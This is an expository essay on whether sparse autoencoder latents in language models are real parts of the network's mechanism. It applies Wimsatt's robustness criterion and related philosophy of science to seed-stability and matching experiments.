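# Robustness tests for whether sparse autoencoder features are real parts of a neural network's mechanism

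## Sparse autoencoders and the parts of a mechanism

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. Many of these items look meaningful to people, such as one that responds to Arabic script and another that responds to DNA sequences. SAEs are a central tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks turn inputs into outputs. Researchers disagree about whether the items are working parts of the network that the SAE has uncovered or products of the SAE's own training that happen to look meaningful.

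### Neurons, directions and superposition

A language model processes text in layers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), every neuron in a layer has a numerical value, called its activation. A layer of 512 neurons therefore produces 512 numbers per token. Together, these numbers can be treated as a vector, or arrow, in a 512-dimensional space with one axis per neuron.

Taking a layer apart neuron by neuron mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. An Alignment Forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, reports that short explanations written by GPT-4 captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of the roughly 307,000 neurons in the language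 model GPT-2.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its layer has dimensions. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, and on this hypothesis each feature has its own direction in activation space but not its own neuron. A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap between directions causes interference, meaning that a reading along one feature's direction includes a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. When features are sparse, meaning that each is present on few inputs, interference is rare and the network can filter out much of it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in small networks trained to compress five features into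 two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and left out the rest. When the features were sparse, it represented more than two, in directions that overlapped.

Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition. Features with perpendicular directions can still mix in every neuron if those directions are at an angle to the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues give another example, in which a single neuron can only be on or off and four mutually exclusive inputs each call for a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one input and about 0.7 if it fires for two unrelated inputs, so training favors a polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Accordingly, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*,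 define superposition without reference to neurons. Their definition requires that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder of a stated kind can recover each feature to within a stated error.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer's activations really are sparse sums of unknown directions, it should be possible to work backward from many activations to the directions. SAEs attempt this. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, an SAE takes an activation vector $h$ and computes

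$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first formula is the encoder, which produces one number for each unit of the SAE, called a latent. The function $\sigma$ keeps these numbers non-negative and mostly zero. The second formula is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of one latent. The latent adds this vector, scaled by its value $z_i$, to the reconstruction. The decoder directions together form the dictionary, and the number of directions is the dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

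Training lowers a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\alpha\sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the tradeoff between reconstruction error and latent use. The original SAE design uses this loss with a ReLU as $\sigma$, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. A TopK SAE needs no penalty because it keeps only the $k$ largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the sparsity directly. Gerasimov and colleagues mostly used 64 active latents out of 16,384. JumpReLU, another common variant, learns a separate threshold for each latent.

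The SAE's loss does not depend on the larger network's output. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a latent's effect on the output can then serve as a check that wasn't used to find the latent. They also preferred a simple encoder to stronger methods for the same problem, because a stronger method might recover structure that the network itself cannot read. An SAE's encoder resembles an ordinary network layer, so the next layer can plausibly extract whatever the encoder can. This makes it more likely that a latent matches something the network could use, but it doesn't show that the network uses it.

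For example, suppose a network with two neurons stores three features along unit directions 120 degrees apart: $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(-0.5,\,0.87)$ and $d_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$. (Some of the trained networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* arranged their features in triangles like this.) At strength 2, the first feature alone produces the activation $(2,0)$, and the second alone produces $(-1,\,1.73)$. The first neuron's value changes with all three features, so anyone who studied that neuron alone would call it polysemantic.

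Suppose an SAE with three latents uses these directions in both encoder and decoder, with zero biases. Given $(2,0)$, the encoder computes the dot products 2, −1 and −1, the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the decoder returns exactly $2d_1=(2,0)$. The latent values $(3,1,1)$ would give the same vector, because the three directions sum to zero. Both sets of values have zero reconstruction error, but the sparsity term favors the first because its values sum to 2 rather than 5. The sparsity term also lowers the latent's value. On this input, an L1-trained SAE minimizes $(2-z)^2+\alpha z$, where $z$ is the first latent's value, which gives $z=2-\alpha/2$, slightly below the correct value of 2. A TopK SAE with $k=1$ can return the full 2.

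The encoder gives wrong values when two features are present together. With the first and second both at strength 1, the activation is $(0.5,\,0.87)$, and the encoder outputs 0.5 for each, half the true value, because each direction picks up −0.5 from the other. No other encoder weights would give correct values for each feature alone and every pair, so the method relies on pairs being rare.

It also depends on the distribution of the activations. The three directions stand out only because the activations lie along them. If the activations were spread evenly around the circle, the SAE would still return three latents, but one could rotate the whole dictionary by any angle without changing the loss. Since an SAE always returns a dictionary, experiments are needed to determine whether a real network's activations single one out.

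### Latents and features

The word "feature" has several meanings in this literature. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and wrote with one in mind, which is roughly that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as units of representation that can't be broken down into simpler independent factors, and mentions older uses in which a feature is an attribute of the input or a concept people can put into words. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as any subspace of a network's representation, meaningful or not. Bricken and colleagues use the word for the SAE's own units.

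Some of this is harmless, but it matters when people confuse what a feature represents with the internal state that represents it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point to the distinction philosophers draw between the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that carries the information, and its content, the thing the state is about. If a direction in activation space represents the Golden Gate Bridge, the direction is the vehicle, the bridge is the content, and only the vehicle can affect anything inside the network.

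It is safest to distinguish latents from features. A latent is a unit of the SAE, with an activation value and a decoder direction. A feature is whatever the latent picks out in the studied network, if it picks out anything. Latents certainly exist, since anyone with the trained SAE can inspect their weights, but it is less certain that features do. When a paper does not distinguish the two, "SAE feature" is a convenient neutral term.

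### What a label shows

Training does not name the latents. To name one, researchers run the network over a large body of text, collect the passages on which the latent is most active, and look for what those passages share. When there are thousands of latents, they use a language model to name them. Bricken and colleagues gave Anthropic's model Claude examples of tokens on which a latent fired and had it write an explanation. They then gave Claude only that explanation and some new text, and had it predict how strongly the latent would fire on each token. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual values, over 540 tokens per latent.

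Claude did this much better for latents than for neurons. One of the researchers also graded samples of both, without knowing which was which, on how well a single explanation fitted them. The median grade was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A grade above 8 loosely meant "quite interpretable", and a grade of 0 meant that the researcher could not form a hypothesis.

However, a latent can look more specific than it is when judged only by the passages that activate it most. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' data. It makes up 98% of the tokens on which their Arabic-script latent fires strongly, but only 25% of those on which it barely fires. Bricken and colleagues therefore sampled from the whole range of activation, and a label based only on top examples deserves less trust.

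A latent's label can be accurate even if the network does not use what the latent detects. For example, Arabic text differs from English text at the input, and traces of that difference will persist in later activations whether or not any later computation depends on them. If an SAE latent picks up those traces, the label "Arabic script" will score well. Bricken and colleagues raised this possibility and responded to it by switching latents off and forcing them on, which changed the model's predictions in the ways the labels implied. Such interventions are a different kind of evidence from the labels. Joshi and colleagues class automatic explanations as associational, because a good explanation separates the contexts where a latent fires from those where it does not, without confirming the latent's causal role. Explanations can score highly even for networks with random weights.

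Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic about whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact. But they took the appearance of similar latents in two separately trained networks as a sign that features have some existence beyond a single model.

### What a mechanism asks of its parts

Calling something part of a mechanism is a stronger claim than calling it readable, and philosophers of science have studied what the claim involves for some thirty years. The movement known as the new mechanism grew out of case studies, mostly in biology, where explaining something usually means describing the mechanism behind it. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to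 a finishing one. One of its examples is the passage of a signal between nerve cells. The first cell releases transmitter molecules, which diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, while releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. They are organized in that the cells must be close together and the steps must happen in order.

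Authors use different terms for the components of a mechanism. Kaiser's *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms* lists "parts" and "component parts" as terms for entities, and "interactions" and "operations" as terms for activities. It finds that most new mechanists agree a mechanism has both kinds of component. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives the minimal definition that the philosopher Stuart Glennan and others later adopted. Under this definition, which drops the requirement of regularity, a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for that phenomenon.

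In a neural network, the entity would be a feature, and its activity would be to take a value on some inputs and thereby change what later layers compute. The organization would be the pattern of influence among features. A feature can be spread over many neurons and still be a component, since Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, expressly count distributed representations among the possible components. Nobody observes features directly, but this does not rule them out either. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, notes that scientists often infer a component with functional tools and still treat it as an essential part. Rabiza concedes that it may be unclear how network structures qualify as mechanistic entities, and responds by assuming that neurons are abstractions of the underlying hardware.

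The harder requirement is relevance, since many things inside a system contribute nothing to a given behavior. Craver's test for relevance, mutual manipulability, has three conditions: the candidate lies within the system, changing the candidate changes the behavior, and changing the behavior changes the candidate. Meeting all three was supposed to be enough, though critics doubt that one can intervene cleanly on a whole and its own part. Glennan had asked for more in 1996, writing that parts need "a kind of robustness and reality apart from their place within that mechanism", so that one could in principle remove a part and study it elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this requirement as perhaps too strong for the short-lived parts of some biochemical mechanisms. The requirement would also be hard for directions in activation space to meet, since a direction removed from its network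 is only a list of numbers.

New mechanists also distinguish a how-possibly account, which describes parts that could produce the phenomenon, from an account of the parts that actually do. A dictionary that reconstructs a layer's activations well is at first a how-possibly account, because other dictionaries may reconstruct them equally well.

Williams and colleagues question whether that should worry anyone. They argue that biological mechanisms have several levels and that the useful level depends on the investigator's purpose, so the assumption that a network has one true decomposition needs to be defended, and seldom is. On their view, it is not a problem if a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. This is a fair point against anyone who expects a single correct list of features. It is a weaker defense of a dictionary whose contents depend on the random seed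 used in training, because the seed doesn't correspond to any purpose or level.

A biologist who reports a new receptor expects other laboratories to find it with other instruments. The philosopher William Wimsatt turned that expectation into a criterion for what is real, which he called robustness. The criterion applies to SAEs with little adjustment. The test is whether a competent investigator using different methods would find the same parts.

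## Wimsatt's robustness criterion and its conditions

People believe a table is really there partly because sight and touch agree about where it ends, and few illusions could mislead both senses in the same way. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, argued that scientists reason similarly about things nobody can see or touch, though they mostly mention this reasoning in footnotes and asides. Wimsatt used the terms "robustness" and "multiple determination" for the idea, taking the word "robustness" from the biologist Richard Levins and much of the idea from the psychologist Donald Campbell.

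Robustness analysis has four procedures. An investigator tries to detect, measure or derive something in several ways that are at least partly independent, looks for what is the same in all the results, determines how widely the agreement holds and what it depends on, and explains the cases where it fails. The different ways can be senses, laboratory techniques, psychological tests or mathematical models with different assumptions.

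A researcher who trains two SAEs and counts the latents they share has done only part of a robustness analysis. The researcher has found some agreement but still doesn't know which changes to the training the shared latents would survive, or why the other latents have no counterpart.

### Boundaries and parts

Wimsatt treats an object as something with many properties, many of which change at its boundary. Methods that respond to different properties therefore find the boundary in roughly the same place. The case for something being real is weaker if only one method can detect it. Wimsatt argues that the method then in effect defines the thing, because there is no other way to test claims about it.

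At first, an SAE feature is known only as whatever one latent responds to, say latent 4,012 of a certain SAE, so "the feature" is just another name for the latent. It becomes more than that if something else, such as the network's predictions or the output of a different method, also changes at the points in a text where the latent fires.

Robust things have many connections to other things. Wimsatt says they are also easier to detect, less likely to be illusions or artifacts, more useful in explanations and a richer source of predictions, so he thinks it reasonable to treat robustness as a criterion of reality.

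However, a robust system need not have robust parts. Wimsatt points out that some systems have clear outer boundaries but divide into radically different parts under different criteria, a problem he had explored in "Complexity and Organization" (1974). An animal's skin, for example, is a good boundary for most purposes, but dividing the body into organs gives different parts than dividing it into cell types.

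A layer of a language model could be such a system. Everyone agrees which numbers belong to the layer, but different methods may divide its activity differently. The methods could also agree on something between the whole layer and a single direction, such as a subspace. A subspace is the set of all vectors that one can build from a few given directions, and many different sets of directions span the same subspace. Any two directions in a plane span it unless they lie along the same line. Two SAEs could therefore agree on a plane but disagree about every direction in it, which would make the plane robust but not the individual latents.

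### The reliability argument

Wimsatt's case for robustness rests on a probability calculation. Suppose an argument has $m$ steps, every step must succeed, and each fails independently with probability $p$. The whole argument succeeds with probability $(1-p)^m$, which shrinks as the argument gets longer. With 20 steps and a 5% chance of failure at each, the probability of success is about 36%.

Now suppose instead that there are $m$ separate routes to the same conclusion and that one sound route is enough. The conclusion loses its support only if every route fails. If the failures are independent, the probability of this is

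$$P(\text{all fail})=p^m.$$

Three independent routes that are each wrong 20% of the time are all wrong in $0.2^3=0.008$, or 0.8%, of cases. Each additional independent route divides that figure by five.

The result depends heavily on independence. Suppose that a shared fault strikes all three routes at once 10% of the time, and that each route is still wrong 20% of the time overall. Each route's own faults must then strike in about 11% of the remaining cases, and all three routes fail together with probability

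$$0.1+0.9\times0.111^3\approx0.101.$$

That is about 10%, more than twelve times the earlier figure, but testing the routes one at a time would not reveal the difference. Adding a hundred more routes with the same shared fault would not bring it below 10%.

The calculation also doesn't give the probability that an agreed result is true, which depends on how common true results are to begin with. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, mentions the worry that such arguments leave out this base rate. For example, 10 of 1,000 candidate features might be real, and three methods might each detect every real feature but wrongly report 20% of the others. If the methods err independently, they will agree on the 10 real features and about 8 false ones, so about 56% of the agreed features are real. With the shared fault, they agree on about 100 false ones, and the share falls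 to about 9%.

### Twelve models with the same mistakes

Wimsatt calls agreement that comes from a shared bias pseudo-robustness. The main example is a dispute about group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on whole groups of organisms as well as on individuals. By the 1970s biologists had built a number of mathematical models of group selection, and almost all of them implied that it could matter only under extreme conditions that are rare in nature.

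The biologist Michael Wade then tested group selection in laboratory populations of flour beetles. He found that it could overwhelm opposing individual selection under a wide range of conditions. Wade went back to twelve of the models to find out why they had all been wrong. Most of their simplifying assumptions differed, but five were common. Every model made at least three of these, and five models made all of them. All five assumptions were biologically false, and each alone worked strongly against group selection.

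One of them, for example, let groups differ in how long they lasted but not in how fast they reproduced, although biologists had known since Darwin that differences in reproduction matter much more. Another amounted to strong blending inheritance between groups. The statistician Ronald Fisher had shown in 1930 that such blending makes evolution at that level practically impossible.

Wimsatt blames the coincidence on habits of thought, above all the habit of seeing a group as a collection of individuals rather than as a unit. Prejudice doesn't explain it, since some of the modelers were sympathetic to group selection. Levins had written that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that a result shared by models with different false assumptions probably doesn't depend on any of those assumptions. The false assumptions in the twelve models were not independent, although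 the models had seemed to be a textbook case of Levins's principle.

SAEs are open to the same mistake. When two SAEs learn nearly the same direction in a 512-dimensional space, chance is very unlikely to be the reason. But SAEs that differ only in their random seeds share the same training data, the same loss and the same assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions. If one of these produces a latent, that latent will appear in SAE after SAE. In the biologists' case, a thirteenth model built in the same way would probably have agreed with the other twelve. An experiment on beetles, which did not depend on the models' assumptions, revealed the error.

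### From robustness to real parts

Robustness bears on whether something exists, but being part of a mechanism takes more. The philosopher Carl Craver argues in *When mechanistic models explain* that the components in an explanatory model must correspond to components in the real system. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted where the planets would appear, but its elaborate system of circles does not explain why they move. Similarly, an SAE can have low reconstruction error without explaining how the network works. Craver also warns that filler terms such as "encode" and "represent", which are common in descriptions of SAE features, can make an activity seem understood when nobody has said what it consists of.

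In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver offers four criteria for telling real components from useful fictions. A real component has a stable cluster of properties. It is robust in Wimsatt's sense, which means that investigators can detect it with different techniques. They can also intervene on it to change other things. Finally, it is physiologically plausible, meaning it occurs when the organism works normally and not only under contrived laboratory conditions. Ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms in and out of nerve cells, began as a conjecture and gained acceptance as biologists determined their structure and learned how they react to particular chemicals.

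All four criteria carry over to SAE features, with some adjustment. The last would require that a feature take its values and have its effects while the network processes ordinary text. An effect that appears only when a researcher forces a latent to many times its normal maximum would not qualify. A feature can also be robust but fail the intervention test. For example, every method of analysis might detect traces of Arabic script that have no effect on what the network does.

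In *Robustness and Reality*, Eronen defends the more modest claim that robustness gives people grounds for believing that a thing is real, but doesn't define what is real. On this view, robustness comes in degrees and depends on what a scientific community can do at a given time. Eronen counts five kinds of access to a thing: detecting it, measuring it, deriving it from theory, producing it and using it in explanations. None is necessary, and adding a new kind probably helps more than adding another method of the same kind. The grounds can also be better for large things than small ones. Eronen thinks people have more reason to believe in neurons than in the Higgs boson, which physicists can detect in very few ways.

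On Eronen's account, robustness is sufficient grounds for believing that something is real, but a lack of robustness doesn't show that it is unreal. In 1969 the neuroscientists Horace Barlow and William Levick recorded signals from hundreds of cells in cat retinas. They positively identified three that, unlike the rest, responded slowly and more strongly the brighter the light. Barlow and Levick thought it risky to conclude that these cells were a distinct type, and Eronen agrees that nobody at the time had good grounds to believe it. Decades later, other researchers discovered a rare kind of retinal cell that has its own light-sensitive pigment and behaves in much the same way. These are very likely the cells that Barlow and Levick saw, and biologists can now study them by staining them, recording from them and knocking out genes.

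A latent that appears in only one of ten SAEs may be like those three cells. Nobody has good reason yet to believe it corresponds to a feature, but its absence from the other nine doesn't prove that there is no feature.

### The mesosome

In biology, too, many observations have agreed on something that did not exist. In the 1950s and 1960s, microscopists using electron microscopes saw bag-shaped membrane structures in bacteria, which they named mesosomes. For about 15 years, they took images of specimens prepared in various ways as evidence for mesosomes. They then concluded that preparing the specimens had produced the structures.

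In 1993 the historian Nicolas Rasmussen used this episode to argue against robustness. He claimed that the microscopists had not used robustness to decide whether mesosomes were real, and would not have been justified in doing so. Culp (1994), in *Defending Robustness*, read more of the research literature and argued that the more robust body of data ultimately went against the mesosome, and that the microscopists were right to use robustness as a reason for calling it an artifact. Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, examined Culp's principles against the same history and argued that the microbiologists instead used "reliable process reasoning", in which scientists trust a result because they have grounds to trust the process that produced it.

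Whether a result is robust depends on which preparations count as different. According to *Bacterial TEM*, a review of how microscopists image bacteria, the widely used methods that dehydrate cells and stain them with metals can create misleading artifacts. Mesosomes are one of its examples. Two preparations can use different chemicals and still damage a membrane in the same way. Eronen therefore calls the mesosome the classic case of pseudo-robustness.

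Culp and Rasmussen can both be partly right. Robustness may well have exposed the mesosome as an artifact once the evidence included methods that did not share the fault. But for 15 years the variety of preparations falsely reassured researchers, who could not have known how much longer to wait by counting them. This is a serious limitation for anyone applying the criterion to SAEs, which came into wide use only around 2023.

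### What makes two methods different

Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that the usual probabilistic definitions of independence between methods don't fit what scientists do. One of these is Wimsatt's own definition, that methods are independent when a failure of one doesn't make a failure of another more likely.

Schupbach's main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. The botanist Robert Brown noticed it in 1827 in pollen from a single species, *Clarkia pulchella*, and wondered whether the grains' unusual shape caused it. He gave up that idea when pollen from other plants moved in the same way. Mineral particles moved too, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. Early in the twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin concluded from this evidence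 that invisible movements within the liquid caused the motion.

Brown's experiments were far from independent in Wimsatt's sense, because two kinds of pollen in the same water under the same light could mislead an observer for many of the same reasons. Brown still needed the second kind, because it ruled out an explanation that the first had left open. Schupbach's general rule is that a new method is worth adding if the favored hypothesis predicts that it will give the same result and a rival hypothesis predicts that it won't.

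This can be put in numbers. Let $H$ be the favored hypothesis, $H'$ a rival that cannot be true if $H$ is, and $E$ the agreement found so far. Suppose that a new method gives the same result, $R$, which $H$ made nearly certain and $H'$ made nearly impossible. Schupbach's analysis then implies that

$$P(H\mid E,R)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{P(H\mid E)}{1-P(H'\mid E)}.$$

If $H$ and its rival $H'$ each had a probability of 40% before the new result, with 20% left for all other explanations, $H$ rises to at least 67%. If $H'$ had started at only 5%, with $H$ still at 40%, the guaranteed minimum would be 42%. The guaranteed gain therefore depends on how credible the rival was. This is why adding new seeds soon stops being useful. The first few make it very unlikely that a recurring latent is an accident of the random starting weights, which leaves little for further seeds to rule out.

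Winsberg (2021), in *What does robustness teach us in climate science*, judges this explanatory account the best available for climate science. A weakness is that researchers can only design a test against a rival explanation that somebody has thought of. In the case of the group-selection models, nobody seems to have suspected the shared assumptions before Wade's experiments. Such unsuspected faults are among the "other explanations" in Schupbach's formula, and a new method may fail to rule them out.

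A related objection is that methods may agree only because of something they share. The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober raised it in 1993 against treating agreement among models as evidence about the world. The philosopher of science Jaakko Kuorikoski and colleagues replied that such agreement can still show that a result doesn't depend on a particular doubtful assumption. This raises confidence in the result only if there is separate evidence for the assumptions that all the models keep. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) reviews this debate.

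Eronen holds that this objection applies to deriving a result from several models, not to detecting a thing in several ways. SAEs fall between the two. They work on measured activations, as an instrument would, but they fit a model that assumes those activations are sparse sums of directions. Agreement between an L1-trained SAE and a TopK SAE is good evidence that a latent doesn't depend on the L1 penalty. To count it as evidence for a feature, one also needs some reason to believe that the sparse-sum assumption is true of the network.

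Methods can also lose their independence during research. Stegenga cites the philosopher William Bechtel's observation that scientists often calibrate new techniques against existing ones. If researchers adjusted a new method until its output resembled that of an existing SAE, the resemblance would not be a second piece of evidence.

### When methods disagree

Stegenga's main complaint is that robustness is least useful when scientists most need help. The conclusion is easy to draw when all the methods agree, but more often they conflict, or give results so different in kind that it is hard to say whether they conflict. Stegenga's example is the evidence available in 2009 on how influenza spreads. Clinicians believed that it spread through close contact, because outbreaks almost never had the scattered pattern of an airborne disease. Some virologists and occupational health experts thought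 it could be airborne, citing mathematical models and a grounded airplane on which one passenger had infected many others. Health authorities had to decide whether hospital staff needed expensive filtering masks. British guidance appealed to the "balance of evidence", but there was no agreed method for weighing the evidence.

Tests of SAE features also use different kinds of measures. Researchers compare two latents by the angle between their directions, judge a label by a correlation, and measure an intervention's effect by the change in the network's predictions. There is no standard way to combine these measures, so a latent with a good label, a weak effect and no match in a second SAE has no overall robustness score.

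Wimsatt's fourth procedure, explaining failures of agreement, is a partial answer. If two instruments give different readings of the same thing, we can learn about the instruments from the difference. Wimsatt describes how scientists combined many satellite images of Mars to average out random noise. This also removed Mars's moon Deimos, because it was never in the same place twice. The scientists knew Deimos was there, so they could adjust the program to bring it back. Houkes and colleagues likewise note that failing to reproduce a result can be more valuable than reproducing it, because the failure may reveal which assumption the result depended on.

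But the scientists could correct their program only because they already knew about Deimos. Wimsatt concedes that how much one learns from a mismatch is directly proportional to how much one already knows. Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model. When a latent from one SAE is missing from another, researchers often can't tell whether it is an artifact of the first SAE or a real feature that the second failed to learn. It is easier to tell with artificial data whose features they chose.

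Hudson's objection is more radical. In a 2014 book, Hudson examined several famous cases of apparent robustness reasoning and argued that each depended on finding one sufficiently reliable process. The reliability calculation partly supports this, since one method that is wrong 1% of the time is better than three that fail together 10% of the time. But scientists must still find out that the method is reliable, usually by trying it on cases where they know the answer or by comparing it with something else. Eronen treats Hudson's and Stegenga's criticisms as constraints that a full account of robustness must meet, not as refutations. Hudson's criticism is still useful for research on SAEs, where it is tempting to repeat an easy test many times because finding out how often it is wrong takes much more work.

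To apply the criterion to SAE features, one can use Schupbach's rule and ask of each test what the researcher varies, what stays fixed and which rival explanation a positive result would count against. Anything that stays fixed across tests could cause a fault they share.

| Test | What varies | What stays fixed | Rival explanation that a positive result counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the SAE | Random seed | Network, data, loss and SAE design | The latent is an accident of the starting weights |
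| Changing the dictionary size | Number of latents | Network, data and general method | The latent exists only because the dictionary had a certain size |
| Using another method | Loss or assumptions about structure | Network and usually the data | The SAE's particular design created the latent |
| Studying another network | The network's weights and sometimes its architecture | The SAE method and often the kind of text | The latent reflects a quirk of one network |
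| Using cases with a known answer | Whether there is a feature to find, and which one | The SAE method | The SAE produces such latents whatever its input |
| Intervening | The latent's value | The input and the network's weights | The latent tracks something that the network does not use |

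## Retraining with a different random seed

A random seed is a number that fixes the starting weights of a training run. It is unrelated to the network under study, so an SAE that recovers the network's features should recover the same ones with any seed. To test this, researchers train one SAE design several times on the same activations, changing only the seed, and count how many latents from one run have a counterpart in the others.

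### Deciding when two latents match

SAEs learn their latents in no particular order, so latent 500 in one run normally has no connection with latent 500 in another. Researchers therefore pair latents by direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

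Two methods for choosing the pairs are common. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing of two dictionaries that has the highest total similarity. Nearest-neighbor matching gives each latent the most similar latent in the other dictionary, even if several latents share a partner. If one SAE has two nearly identical latents for Arabic script and another SAE has only one, nearest-neighbor matching counts both duplicates as matched, but the Hungarian algorithm leaves one of them with an unrelated partner.

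In practice, the choice of matching method has little effect on which latents are matched. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced nearest-neighbor matching with the Hungarian algorithm, the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%. Nearest-neighbor matching needs much less time and memory. The research group EleutherAI reported in a blog post that the Hungarian algorithm took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory to pair two dictionaries of 131,000 latents.

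Whichever method they use, researchers usually count a pair as a match if its cosine similarity is at least 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees or less. Random directions are almost never this similar in a space with hundreds of dimensions. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically within 0.04 of zero, and the best match for a given direction among 16,384 random ones averages only about 0.14. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, derived this kind of chance level mathematically and found that it agreed with simulations to within 0.03%. The chance level is higher in smaller spaces, at about 0.3 for Liu's 128-dimensional network.

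But two latents that match at a cosine similarity of 0.7 are far from identical. If both are unit vectors, the part of one that lies along the other has length 0.7, so it accounts for only 49% of the squared length, and the other 51% is perpendicular. Two perpendicular latents can even match the same third latent, if it lies midway between them.

EleutherAI found that pairs form two clusters, one of high similarity and one of low, so the threshold is less of a problem than it would be if most pairs fell near it. The group chose 0.7 because it excludes more than 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder directions give different matches. Raising or lowering the threshold changes how many latents count as recurring, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that it doesn't change which types of SAE are most consistent.

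### How many latents recur

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports the best-known result: only 42% of latents were shared between SAEs trained with different random seeds. (EleutherAI's earlier post on the work gave 53%.) These were TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on one feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose matched encoder and decoder directions separately with the Hungarian algorithm, and counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings and both similarities were at least 0.7. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% of latents were shared.

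Paulo and Belrose then compared nine runs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each new run, only about 1% would have had no counterpart. So latents must differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. The share of latents found in only one run fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would have no counterpart however many runs were added.

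Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent and then use the description to identify text on which the latent fired. Latents that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but many found in only one run also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description identified the right text 87% of the time. Its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to stray characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the first SAE would have had no reason to doubt the citation latent.

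Larger dictionaries and higher values of $k$, the number of latents that can be active at once, reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. These differences help explain why earlier researchers, who used smaller L1-trained SAEs on GPT-2, found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the loss function's many local minima (solutions that no small change can improve), since different starting weights lead to different minima. They conclude that an SAE's features are best seen as a useful way of dividing up activation space, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

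### Reappearance rates

A comparison of two runs gives one overall percentage. To find out which latents recur, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They took one as the anchor and gave each of its latents a reappearance rate,

$$\hat p_i=\frac{X_i}{95},$$

where $X_i$ is the number of the other 95 SAEs that contain a match for latent $i$. They called a latent stable if its rate was at least 95% and unstable if its rate was at most 5%.

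The rates clustered near 0% and 100% and averaged about 75%. That average is well above Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and studied a different model with smaller dictionaries. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The remaining 38% recurred in some runs but not others, so the latents do not divide cleanly into stable and unstable groups.

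Unstable latents tended to respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tor", while stable latents more often responded to phrases or grammatical constructions, such as "so as to" and other expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents but only 11% of those for stable latents. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from these descriptions alone with 88% accuracy. Unstable latents also fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable latents.

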